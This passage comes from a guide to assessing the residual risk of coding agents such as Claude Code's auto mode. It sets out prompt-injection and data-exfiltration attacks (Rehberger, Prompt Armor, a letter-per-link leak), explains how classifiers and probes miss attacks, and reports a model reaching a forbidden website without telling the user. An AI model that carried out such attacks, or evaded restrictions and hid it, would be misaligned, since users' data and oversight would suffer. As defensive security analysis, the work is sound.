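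In Rehberger's attack, the model did what the user asked, but the attacker had set up its surroundings so that ordinary steps led to harm. The model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison (2026) at first discussed the attack as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction. A test that only looks for obeyed instructions can miss this type of attack, so an assessor should ask what downloaded files could do as well as what their text tells the agent to do. In a few runs Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command.

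Хакер's *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, describes Anthropic's reply to Rehberger's report. The company closed the report as "Informative" and said the system was working normally. It described auto mode as a convenience that assesses risks automatically but isn't guaranteed to stop sophisticated injections or attacks that combine several harmless-looking steps. This account comes from Rehberger. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic hadn't commented publicly.

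The reply is consistent with Anthropic's announcement of the new default, which says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. But the announcement gives much more space to the zero figure, and the system card calls auto mode Anthropic's "strongest set of safeguards". A company that approved auto mode because of that figure should reconsider its decision in light of the reply.

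### How to read an attack success rate

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which agent and mode the testers used, who attacked it, how many attempts they had, and what counted as success. The table gives these details for the tests above.

| Test | Agent and mode | Attacker | Attempts | Success means | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIShellJack | Cursor and Copilot, 2025 versions | Fixed set in rules files | 314 attacks | A harmful command ran | 41–84% |
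| Yang and colleagues | Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, automatic approval | Fixed set of skill files | About one per file and agent | The agent declared it would run the command, or ran it | About 96%; 72–74% |
| Anthropic, browser | Opus 5 in Claude Cowork, auto mode | Professional red-teamers | 129 × 10 | An automatic check confirmed the injection | 0% |
| Anthropic, coding | Opus 5 without safeguards | Automated, trained on earlier models | 40 × 200 | An injection succeeded | 0.56% |
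| Trajectory Labs | Opus 5 in Claude Code, auto mode | Attacks optimised against Opus 4.7 | 72 × 10 | A harmful, irreversible action, such as data theft | 0% |
| Rehberger | Opus 5 in Claude Code, auto mode | One researcher targeting this product | 3 × 5 | The attacker's code ran | 60–80% |

Settings that seem minor can greatly change how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's coding test, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 7% of the time with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, and 17% without it. The type of task also affects the success rate. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time.

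By the 200th attempt in that interface, the rate without safeguards had reached 78.6%. A vendor can therefore publish a low or a high figure for the same model, depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. For Opus 5 in the coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

The successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios than we would expect if every attempt were equally likely to succeed. With an independent 0.56% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200, or about 67%, and the attacker would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios. It succeeded in only 13, so some scenarios are much weaker than others, and an attacker who finds a weak one can keep using it.

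For the same reason, the 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test are weaker evidence than 720 unrelated attacks would be. Counting the 72 scenarios is safer. By the method used in the test of the model's scope, no successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of such scenarios. That bound applies only to scenarios like those in the test.

Anthropic argues that its tests are deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument only partly applies to Claude Code, because attackers can subscribe to it and practise on their own computers, where the target can't see them. But they can't practise on the target's restrictions unless they learn what those are.

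If the harness, model and mode in a published test match the company's own, the assessor can use the test's attack success rate as a rough guide to common attacks. A low rate doesn't justify a low likelihood rating for attacks aimed specifically at the company. For those, it is more honest to assume that an attack can succeed and ask what it would achieve.

### Restricting sources and reviewing instruction files

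The most direct control is to keep hostile text from reaching the model, but this has to be enforced outside the model. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic found that a near-final version of Opus 5 had used a command-line program to open a website that its web tool couldn't reach, although its instructions clearly forbade this, and hadn't told the user. Attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions were rare, at fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, but a firewall rule applies even when the model ignores an instruction not to browse.

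The company planned to have staff read each issue from an outsider before the agent did. Staff need to read the raw text, because a web page can hide text from them that the model still receives. It is safer for them to write a new ticket in their own words and let the agent read only that. This takes a few minutes per bug, and the ticket may omit a detail the agent needs, such as the exact error message. The billing team can probably manage this, but a popular open-source project with hundreds of issues a week can't.

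Instruction and skill files should go through the same process as code. Each needs an owner, a colleague should review every change, and the agent should load only approved versions. The review has to cover any scripts that come with a skill. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the harmful command was in the skill file, where an attentive reviewer would have had a good chance of spotting it. The company should reject skills that download further instructions when they run, because a review covers only the version the reviewer saw.

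### Classifiers

In Claude Code's auto mode, probes scan tool outputs for planted instructions, and a classifier checks the agent's proposed actions. In the coding test, the probes alone reduced the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack from 13 to 4.

Anthropic reports a two-week test of the classifier by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This suggests a real improvement, but a 7% miss rate is still high if an attacker can keep trying.

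The probes let through about a third of the successful attempts (0.18 ÷ 0.56) and the classifier missed 7%, but an assessor shouldn't multiply these rates to conclude that only about 2% would get past both. That calculation relies on Anthropic's argument that an attack has to defeat both checks independently, and a single design can weaken both. Rehberger's attack contained no planted instruction for the probes to find, and its steps looked harmless to the classifier.

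The classifier is still useful, especially against accidents. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code may go back to requiring the developer's approval, so the final decision may fall to someone who rarely sees such prompts.

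### Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

The company could apply AWS's advice to separate these two agents to issue 123 as follows:

1. A reading agent receives the issue. It has no tools and no credentials.
2. It fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the date that causes the crash, the affected function and the error code.
3. An ordinary program checks that the date is a date, that the function and the error code are on approved lists, and that the form contains nothing else.
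4. The acting agent receives the form and fixes the bug without seeing the issue.

Planted text could make the reading agent enter the wrong date, but a date can't contain an instruction for the acting agent to copy a file. The protection is weaker if the form has a free-text field, because the reading agent might repeat the attacker's instructions there. The acting agent might also trust the form too much. The system card mentions internal reports and early measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them.

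None of the tests above measured this arrangement, so the case for it depends on its design. The arrangement also protects only against text that the reading agent handles. The acting agent still reads the repository and its packages, so the company has to control those sources in another way.

### Testing the company's own sources

The company should also test its own setup by planting an instruction in each source in turn, asking the agent to send a fake key to a server the company owns. Because sending a real key would be harmful, this request tests the classifier as well as the model, whereas a request to create an empty file would test only the model.

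The assessor should record how far each attempt got. The agent may ignore the instruction, the classifier may block the action, or the firewall may stop the connection. If only the firewall stopped it, the company depends on the firewall to block attacks from that source. The assessor should also check that the planted text and the attempted action appear in the logs.

These tests won't produce a reliable success rate. If an attack fails in all twenty runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, and an assessor who writes a simple test instruction is a much weaker attacker than Rehberger. Hiring a specialist is worthwhile for agents that must read strangers' text and also have valuable access.

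### A specimen statement for the prompt layer

The billing program's residual-risk statement for this layer might read as follows. As before, the company, its ratings and its test results are invented.

Outsiders can no longer open issues in the billing repository. They report bugs through a support form, and staff write each issue in their own words. The agent also reads the developer's request, the repository, and the packages it uses with their documentation. A colleague has reviewed every instruction and skill file in the container. Central settings turn on auto mode and turn off web tools, MCP servers and memory. The remaining outside text comes from packages and from customers' words that staff copy by mistake. We planted test instructions in both and ran 20 tests of each. The agent ignored all the instructions in issues but followed one in a package's documentation. Auto mode did not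 block the action, but the firewall stopped the fake key from leaving. The machine assessment left three risks open, and we rated how likely planted text is to cause each one. We rate **theft of source code** as low, because an attacker would need to get text into a package we use and receive the code through an approved address. We rate **damage to the code** as medium, because the agent can change code without contacting any outside address, and a subtle flaw could pass review. We rate **escape from the container** as low, because the attacker would also need a flaw in the container software or the laptop's kernel. These ratings assume attacks that are not designed for our setup. We have no reliable figure for attacks that are, and we assume that they could take control of the agent. The support manager owns the rule on rewriting issues, and the lead developer owns the list of approved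 packages and skill files. The head of billing will decide on the three risks after we combine this assessment with the other two.

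## Combining the layers into a statement of residual risk

The head of billing now has three assessments and three risks left to decide on. The layers combine differently depending on how the harm comes about, so averaging the results or taking the worst would give a wrong answer. The assessor has to trace each route from cause to loss and note which protections could stop the harm.

Planted instructions lead to a theft only if the agent follows them and the machine's limits fail, so the assessor multiplies the two chances. A breach of the provider's systems can expose stored code even if nobody attacks the agent, so the assessor adds its chance to the total. A harmful update to the provider's client begins at the provider but runs on the developer's machine, where the container and firewall still limit it, although they can't protect code that the company has already sent to the provider.

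*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) likewise calculates risk separately for each failure path. In its framework, a control lowers the risk only on paths that include it. For the billing program, the firewall is on the path to theft of source code but not on the path to damage to the code. The second factor on the damage path is the chance that reviewers miss a flaw. An assessor who subtracts every control from one overall score would count the firewall as reducing both risks.

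### An invented case with 50 developers

Suppose the company gives the agent to 50 developers on several projects, some of which take in text from outsiders. All the figures in this case are invented. Each developer runs four sessions a day on 240 days a year, which makes 48,000 sessions. One session in 10,000 meets hostile text, 20% of those attacks succeed in steering the agent, and containment fails in 10% of the successful attacks. A breach means that company data reaches the attacker. The expected number of breaches a year is:

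48,000 × 0.0001 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.096

That is roughly one every ten years. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − (1 − *hac*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of sessions that year, *h* is the share of sessions that meet hostile text, *a* is the attack success rate and *c* is the share of successful attacks that containment fails to stop. When breaches are rare, 1 − e^(−*Nhac*) is almost identical and easier to calculate.

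| Situation | Calculation | Chance of at least one breach a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Containment fails in 10% of successful attacks | 1 − e^(−0.096) | 9.2% |
| No containment | 1 − e^(−0.96) | 62% |
| A shared fault makes containment fail in half of successful attacks | 1 − e^(−0.48) | 38% |
| As in the first row, plus an independent 2% chance of a breach at the provider | 1 − (1 − 0.092) × (1 − 0.02) | 11.0% |

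The last row is slightly less than the simple sum of 11.2% because both breaches could happen in the same year. To include the risk of a harmful update, the company would multiply the chance of no breach by another factor. If the chance of such an update were also 2% a year and containment stopped half of them, that factor would be (1 − 0.02 × 0.5), and the total risk would rise to 11.9%.

Containment cuts the expected number of breaches per year by a factor of ten, but the chance of at least one breach by a factor of less than seven, because a year with three breaches counts the same as a year with one. The company should use the expected number to decide how much to spend on containment. If each breach costs £200,000, containment saves (0.96 − 0.096) × £200,000, or about £173,000 a year. The company shouldn't multiply the 11.0% by £200,000, because a breach at the provider could expose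 many developers' sessions or only a few old ones, so it needs its own estimate of impact.

### The inputs nobody can measure well

The company can count its sessions but not how many of them encounter hostile text, because it only knows about the attacks it notices. Published attack success rates range from zero to about 96%, depending on the agent, the attacker and the definition of success. The company's own containment tests cover ordinary attempts and provide little evidence of what a skilled attacker could do. A customer has hardly any data on breaches at the provider.

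The next table changes one input at a time, then all three together.

| Change to the invented case | Expected breaches a year | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile text in 1 session in 100,000 | 0.0096 | 1.0% |
| Hostile text in 1 session in 1,000 | 0.96 | 62% |
| 2% of attacks succeed | 0.0096 | 1.0% |
| 80% of attacks succeed | 0.384 | 32% |
| Containment fails in 1% of successful attacks | 0.0096 | 1.0% |
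| Containment fails in 50% of successful attacks | 0.48 | 38% |
| All three low values | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| All three high values | 19.2 | Almost 100% |

The calculation can give anything from 0.01% to near certainty, so it is a poor forecast but more useful for comparing controls. Because the inputs multiply, halving any of them halves the expected number of breaches, whatever the true values of the others. Of the three uncertain inputs, containment is the easiest for the company to test and improve, so it is usually a good place to spend the next week of work.

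The formula also assumes that hostile sessions arrive independently, but a poisoned package would reach many developers in the same week. Suppose hostile text arrives in campaigns that each hit 48 sessions, with one campaign every ten years on average. The expected number of breaches is still 0.096 a year, but breaches now tend to come together. The chance of at least one in a year therefore falls to about 6%, and years with a breach have more of them on average.

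A determined attacker is a bigger problem for the calculation because they keep trying until something works. Willison argues that if 1% of attacks get through, an attacker will find one of them. For attacks aimed at the company, the assessor should therefore keep the prompt assessment's assumption that they succeed and set the attack success rate to 100%. With the other inputs unchanged, the yearly chance becomes 38%, and containment is the only remaining protection.

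### When one fault defeats two protections

Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate layers can give a very low combined risk, but the result is valid only if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which a single safety technique fails with a probability of one in a hundred, while several such techniques all fail together with a probability of one in ten billion.

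In the invented case, the residual risk depends on how often containment fails *when an attack has succeeded*. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, defines a barrier's failure rate in the same way, as the chance that it fails when it is required. A company is more likely to have measured how often containment fails in general, and that rate can be much lower.

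In a hypothetical set of 100 sessions in which the agent reads hostile text, the attack succeeds in 20 and containment fails in 10. If the two are unrelated, about 2 sessions have both. If a shared fault causes both, all 10 containment failures could fall within the 20 successful attacks. Containment would then fail in half of the successful attacks, although its overall failure rate is still 10%. The same effect accounts for the rise from 9.2% to 38%.

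Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for the chance that two protections with failure rates *p* and *q* both fail on the same input:

*pq* + *ρ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the failures, which is zero when they are unrelated. With *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1, the formula gives a joint failure rate of 0.02 + 0.12*ρ*. A moderate correlation of 0.3 raises that rate from 2% to 5.6% and the yearly chance of a breach from 9.2% to about 24%. The highest correlation these two rates allow is about 0.67, which gives the 38% yearly chance. Even then, containment is worth having, since the yearly chance without it is 62%.

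Dependence between failures matters much less when risks are added than when they are multiplied. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that when failures tend to occur together, assuming independence understates the chance that two protections both fail and overstates the chance that at least one part of a system fails. If breaches at the provider and on the laptops tended to happen in the same years, the combined 11.0% would be slightly too high, but the true figure could not be below 9.2%. An assessor with limited time should look for shared faults among protections whose failure probabilities are multiplied.

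Layers can fail together for mundane reasons. One central settings file may turn on both auto mode and the sandbox, so if it fails to load, neither is on. A tired developer may approve the harmful command and then the new network address it needs. An attacker skilled enough to steer the agent is also more likely than average to know a way around the firewall. Pipelines, which have wider access, are another shared weakness. In Goel's small experiment, scripts that the agent ran through a pipeline leaked secrets in all ten runs without mitigations.

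The best measurement for agents comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026; a different Yang from the one who studied skill files), which tested checks that decide whether to let an agent's proposed action run. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test set contained 560 actions that the checks should block.

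| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge added much less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest, and using one from another vendor made little difference. Improving a single check didn't necessarily improve the combination either. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own misses by 20% but caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through.

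A company that already has a model-based classifier should therefore probably add a fixed rule or a firewall before it adds another model. Yang found no detectable link between the rules' failures and the judges' failures, but could not establish that they were independent. The study also included no attacks adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even if the rules fail independently of the judges, they can still perform badly. On one set of unfamiliar cases, they missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked.

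The results also depended on how the study counted actions that a check passed to a human. One judge passed on 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those count as stopped and 9.8% if they don't. Given approval fatigue, a company shouldn't count an action as stopped just because a person will see it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are another reason to test the protections together. They attacked seven safeguards on older open models, trying to obtain forbidden answers rather than control an agent. In every comparison with enough data to tell, the attack success rate estimated from separate tests was lower than the rate measured against the assembled system. For the 50 developers, the equivalent would be to plant instructions in a session with every control active, then repeat the test with one control deliberately broken.

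The provider and prompt layers can also be linked. Software Mansion's *Security*, a chapter in a guide to coding agents, lists a February 2026 incident at Cline, which makes a coding agent. A malicious issue reached an AI-powered workflow that had too much authority, and the attack ended with the publication of a malicious package. The incident began as a prompt-layer failure at Cline and became a provider-layer failure for anyone who installed the package. An assessor estimating the chance of a harmful update therefore has reason to ask whether the provider lets its own agents read strangers' text near its release process.

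### The lethal trifecta

Some combinations are dangerous enough to forbid without estimating the risk. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best known, in which an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. The untrusted content belongs to the prompt layer and the other two elements belong to the machine layer, so an assessor who looks at one layer at a time could approve all three and miss the combination.

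A filter makes one factor in the formula smaller, whereas removing an element reduces that factor to zero. Willison insists on removal because filter vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web application security.

| Element removed | What this achieves | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private data | The agent has nothing confidential to leak. | An outsider can use the agent to do work at the company's expense. |
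| Untrusted content | Outsiders have no way to instruct the agent. | The agent or a careless colleague can still make a mistake. |
| External communication | The data has no way out. | Planted instructions can still make the agent delete files or write flawed code. |

People disagree about which element to remove. Willison thinks external communication is by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. He welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules instead of asking a model to spot attacks. Software Mansion calls blocking outward communication "surprisingly impractical", because links, response messages and compromised tools can all carry data. It also thinks private data usually can't be removed from a coding agent's work, because the company's code is itself private.

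Two attacks on Anthropic's products, both described by Willison, support Software Mansion's caution. In January 2026 the security company Prompt Armor showed that Claude Cowork could leak files even though it could contact only approved addresses. Those addresses included Anthropic's API, so planted instructions could have the agent upload files to the attacker's Anthropic account using the attacker's API key. The other attack, published in July, targeted Claude's chat product, which could open only certain web addresses, including links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and had Claude spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic has since fixed this second flaw.

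The billing team's firewall also allows connections to Anthropic, so it reduces the third element without removing it. The company could narrow the gap with a proxy that replaces the access key in every request with the company's own, so that files uploaded to Anthropic land in the company's account. Cutting off communication altogether may be realistic for a chat product, but a coding agent that needs packages and a remote model will usually have some connection left, so its residual risk is above zero.

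Auto mode lowers the success rate of attacks but removes none of the three elements of the "lethal trifecta". Anthropic reported in a post that none of 720 test attacks had succeeded against auto mode, and one of its staff suggested that "defeating the lethal trifecta" would have been a better title. Willison asked for independent confirmation and proposed an attack he thought no version of auto mode could stop. In it, a package's documentation contains an instruction for the agent to fetch some "model files" before running the tests, but the command provided installs a program to steal data.

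Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* widens the third element to include changing anything as well as communicating externally. Under the rule, an agent should combine at most two of the three elements in one session until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection. The wider definition covers sabotage as well as theft, but it makes the rule strict for coding agents, which change files by design. A session that edits private code should not read strangers' text, so the company would need one session to turn the customer's report into a checked form and another to fix the bug.

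Neither rule covers accidents. Software Mansion also lists a case from March 2026 in which an agent ran a command that wiped a company's production infrastructure, with no attacker involved. An assessment that ends with the trifecta would leave such accidents out of the residual risk.

### Ratings against numbers

Many organisations prefer ratings to these calculations. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is typical. A team scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. Likelihood is the chance of the event within a year or another period, and its five levels are under 5%, 5–20%, 20–50%, 50–80% and over 80%.

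On this scale, the 9.2% and 11.0% from the invented case both score 2, the 38% scores 3 and the 62% scores 4. The team would see the effect of removing containment but not of adding the provider. This matters little here, because the inputs are too uncertain to distinguish 9% from 11%. The lowest level is more of a problem for security, because a 4% chance gets the same score as a one-in-a-million chance.

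*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the standard criticism of such tables, usually called risk matrices. Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. If frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as with many security risks, the ratings can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to judge which categories apply.

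The toolkit's likelihood levels can produce the same reversal. Suppose impact level 3 covers losses from £100,000 to £1 million (an invented range). A 21% chance of losing £110,000 scores 3 × 3 = 9, and its expected loss is £23,100. A 19% chance of losing £900,000 scores 2 × 3 = 6, but its expected loss is £171,000. A company that dealt with the higher score first would start with the much smaller risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples of such a reversal, involving fuel leaks and a US military standard.

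Defenders of matrices mostly accept this mathematics. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, lists many of the same limitations but values matrices for keeping a workshop on track, making priorities more consistent and presenting complicated data simply, and says the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a separate reply, he argues that the critics' findings are mainly valid within the scope of their studies, but that a poorly defined matrix examined apart from its inputs doesn't reflect real use. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, describes some of the flaws as correctable and others as harder to fix. It notes that the Norwegian industry standard NORSOK recommends matrices for most of its examples of risk analysis.

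Talbot is right that a good discussion can correct a bad score, and Cox himself observed that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions. But people can have the same discussion about a range of percentages, without multiplying the numbers assigned to risk levels, which don't measure anything. A single percentage can also mislead, since "9.2%" looks far more certain than its inputs. It is probably best to combine the risks as ranges and convert only the final result to the company's usual scale, so that anyone who disagrees can see which input to challenge.

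### How three acceptable ratings can hide an unacceptable whole

Ratings are weakest when a company has to combine them. A common shortcut is to take the highest of the three layer ratings. In the invented case, the chance that at least one attack steers an agent is 62% a year, which is "likely" on the toolkit's scale. Containment fails in only 10% of successful attacks, so the yearly chance of a breach is 9.2%, or "unlikely". Under the shortcut, the breach would be rated "likely", which is too high because a breach requires both a successful attack and a containment failure.

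When the chances add, the shortcut understates the risk instead. Suppose each layer has its own route to a serious incident: the provider leaks stored sessions, the agent accidentally deletes something important, or planted text leads to a theft that gets past containment. Each has an 8% chance of happening in a year, and the company will accept up to a 20% chance of any serious incident. All three assessors report "unlikely" and recommend approval. But the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.92^3, or 22%, which is over the limit.

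*MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling attacks on AI agents, avoids this by rating both the easiest single path, which an attacker is likely to try first, and the total exposure across all feasible paths. The total exposure reveals when several similar paths add up to a serious risk even though none of them stands out.

The ratings can also depend on each other without anyone noticing. The prompt assessor may accept a 20% attack success rate, expecting containment to stop most attacks, while the machine assessor accepts a weak firewall, expecting few attacks to succeed. Each decision looks reasonable alone but relies on a control that the other assessor has decided not to strengthen.

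Counting a control twice has a similar effect. If the prompt assessor treats an attack as unsuccessful whenever the firewall blocks it, the firewall has already lowered the attack success rate from 20% to 2%. Multiplying by the 10% containment failure rate would count the firewall again and turn 9.2% into about 1%. More generally, Karim and colleagues point out that the effects of controls multiply only when the controls are roughly separate, and that an assessor has to model overlapping controls together. Because the prompt assessor records how far each test attack got, the combined assessment can count each control once.

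Risks that are approved team by team can add up in the same way, so somebody has to be responsible for the total. If ten departments each had the same setup as the 50 developers, each would have a 9.2% chance of a breach, but the chance of at least one breach across the company would be 62%.

### The parts of a usable statement

A residual-risk statement has six parts. The right-hand column fills them in for theft by planted instructions in the invented case.

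| Part | What it should contain | For the 50 developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | The cause, the asset and the loss | Text written by an outsider makes the agent send a project's source code to an attacker. |
| Controls assumed | Every control on this route, with the date of its last test | All 50 developers run the agent in a container behind a firewall. The security team tested both on 1 September. |
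| Likelihood | A yearly chance, a plausible range and the calculation | About 9%. The range is 1% to 62% if the estimate of hostile text is wrong by a factor of ten. |
| Impact | The likely loss and the worst plausible one | £200,000 for one project. The loss would be greater if the agent's token opened other repositories. |
| Confidence | The quality of the evidence and its weakest input | Low. The frequency of hostile text is a guess, and no skilled attacker took part in the tests. |
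| Owner | The named person who has authority to accept this risk | The head of engineering, by name. |

The list of controls lets a later reader recalculate the risk when something changes. If a developer asks to run the agent without the container and firewall, the reader can see from the statement's figures that the likelihood would rise from about 9% to 62%, which a rating of "low" alone would not show.

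Confidence needs its own line because it affects what the owner decides. If the risk is put at 9%, the owner can compare a well-tested figure with the company's limit, but might respond to a guess by approving a one-month trial to find out how often hostile text turns up. The trial would help only if the logs could reveal an attack, since otherwise a month without alerts would not be evidence that no attacks had occurred. Karim and colleagues similarly report poor visibility as a separate penalty instead of including it in their estimate of how well the controls work.

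The provider's 2% should have its own statement, with its own controls and impact, and the company can report the combined 11.0% beside the two statements. Different people can own the controls, such as the firewall or the list of approved packages. But one person has to own the risk of the whole route. Otherwise, three people could each accept a third of it without anyone accepting the risk that the code is stolen.

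## How organisations decide what to allow

The head of billing can compare the billing program's remaining risks with those that other organisations have decided to accept. Several public bodies and companies have published their rules for coding agents. These organisations are probably more careful than most, since an organisation that has made no decision has nothing to publish. Most of the rules apply to a whole organisation, so they are less specific than a decision about one program.

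### Maryland: high risk and limited risk at once

*AI Governance Card* (Abiola and Maffeo, 2026) sets out rules for every executive-branch agency of the US state of Maryland and grades coding assistants by autonomy. A tool that completes single lines carries minimal or limited risk because the developer reviews its work constantly. A tool that writes blocks of code for the developer to copy across carries limited risk. A tool that edits files and runs commands carries high risk because it could make unintended changes or leak data.

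The card then classifies coding assistants "broadly" as Limited Risk, because they don't make critical decisions about individuals. So a coding agent seems to be high risk on one scale and limited risk on the other.

The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *The State of Maryland's Responsible AI Policy Implementation Guidance* (2025) provides the second scale, which sorts AI systems mainly by their effect on people and the sensitivity of the data they process. Its examples of high-risk systems include tools that decide who qualifies for housing assistance and tools that recommend suspects to the police. An agent that fixes the leap-day bug does neither, but it could delete every customer's bill if it had access to the live database, and the scale has no separate test for that access.

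The card partly makes up for this with three triggers that raise the rating to High:

- Staff give the assistant access to sensitive files.
- Staff ask it to execute commands without explicit approval.
- Its privacy settings allow the vendor to train on the state's data.

Read literally, the triggers cover much ordinary agent use. An agent on a laptop without a sandbox can usually read the developer's keys, and Claude Code's auto mode runs commands without asking. The department advises agencies to choose the higher category when they are unsure, so it seems sensible to rate an agent High until someone has checked all three triggers. But a High rating requires an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a formal study of a system's effects. The required safeguards include cybersecurity measures, but also bias testing, which has little to do with whether an agent can reach a production key.

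Maryland's list of tools may matter more in practice than either scale. Agencies may use Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Google AI Studio through government or enterprise arrangements. They may run Cursor and Google's Jules only in sandboxes with a chief information officer's approval, and Cline is "not for production use". But Maryland approves whole products, even though the risk depends on how developers use them. The card gives Copilot's inline suggestions as its example of low autonomy, although Copilot also has an agent mode and a command-line agent. A developer can therefore move from the lowest level of autonomy to the highest within one approved product.

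Maryland requires developers to use files such as `.gitignore` and `.copilotignore` to stop the assistant from reading secrets, but this condition may also be less effective than it appears. A `.gitignore` file keeps secrets out of commits, but an agent can still read them. For Copilot, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* tells administrators to enter exclusions in the repository's settings. It also warned that neither agent mode in code editors nor the command-line agent supported them. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced on 2 September that the command-line agent now supports exclusions, but did not mention agent mode in editors. An agency that relies on this condition should test it with a fake secret in each version of the assistant its developers use.

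### UK government: one set of guidance, several decisions

The Government Digital Service publishes *AI Insights* but leaves approval to each department. Its support programme for departments likewise offers "configuration guidance rather than prescriptive security approval", according to AI Engineering Lab's *Senior leaders and decision-makers*. Departments have reached quite different decisions.

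**The Home Office** allows only tools on its Technology Register. *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, its standard last updated in March 2026, requires a person to review AI-assisted work before it reaches production. Developers must also mark such changes, for example with "[AI-assisted]" in the commit message, and teams must plan how they would detect and recover from failures. These are good rules for the agent's output, but the standard doesn't mention sandboxes or prompt injection, though entries in the register may add conditions for particular tools. Two months later, the Home Office's guidance for product teams listed trials of agentic coding, in which the assistant "is allowed to code on its own", among the ways its engineers use Copilot. A team in such a trial could meet the review requirement and still expose a key before anyone reviewed the code.

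**Defra**, the environment department, has a *Claude Code - Detailed Guide* (2025) that deals almost entirely with the provider. According to a note at the top, ChatGPT Deep Research generated it on 23 June 2025. The guide tells teams to check the classification of their data, get approval from IT security, have lawyers review the data processing terms and train staff. It also covers hosting regions, retention, certificates and audit logs. For the machine layer, it mostly relies on Claude Code asking for permission before changing files or running commands, which is no longer the usual default. It doesn't cover sandboxes or prompt injection.

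Defra's newer *Deliver with AI* toolkit warns that prompt injection can't be fully fixed. It tells staff to keep human approval for anything that writes to a database, runs a command or merges code. For a coding agent, that would rule out auto mode and bring back the approval requests that people accept without reading.

The Ministry of Justice's draft *AI Coding Assistant Strategy* (12 June 2026) acknowledges that teams have adopted tools independently, with no agreed list of approved tools and no standard configuration. It gives the number of confirmed data exposures as "unknown". Yet it also describes GitHub Copilot, Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and AWS Kiro as approved for use with the ministry's code and data.

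The list may be a first attempt to fill the gap. But the draft strategy also puts the share of approved tools with a confirmed security configuration at 0%, and one of its principles rules out approving tools that can't meet the security baseline. If the ministry adopts the draft as written, it will have approved five tools before confirming that any of them meets that condition. It planned to publish the configuration by September 2026 and to have every approved tool meet it by March 2027.

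The draft also requires every user of a coding agent to apply a standard set of prompts meant to keep agents "within approved security and data handling boundaries". On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents (MLex, *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning*, 2026). The advice tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone and always to run agents in a sandbox, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

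The courts service, HMCTS, which is part of the ministry, already required this. HMCTS's *Agentic Coding*, last reviewed in December 2025, says developers must run agents in a container that has no access to their home folder or login keys. Its network rule is weaker, because it only recommends blocking unnecessary domains and refers to a list of blocked domains rather than permitted ones. An agent that found a secret inside the container could send it to any address that wasn't blocked.

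### Private code and real credentials

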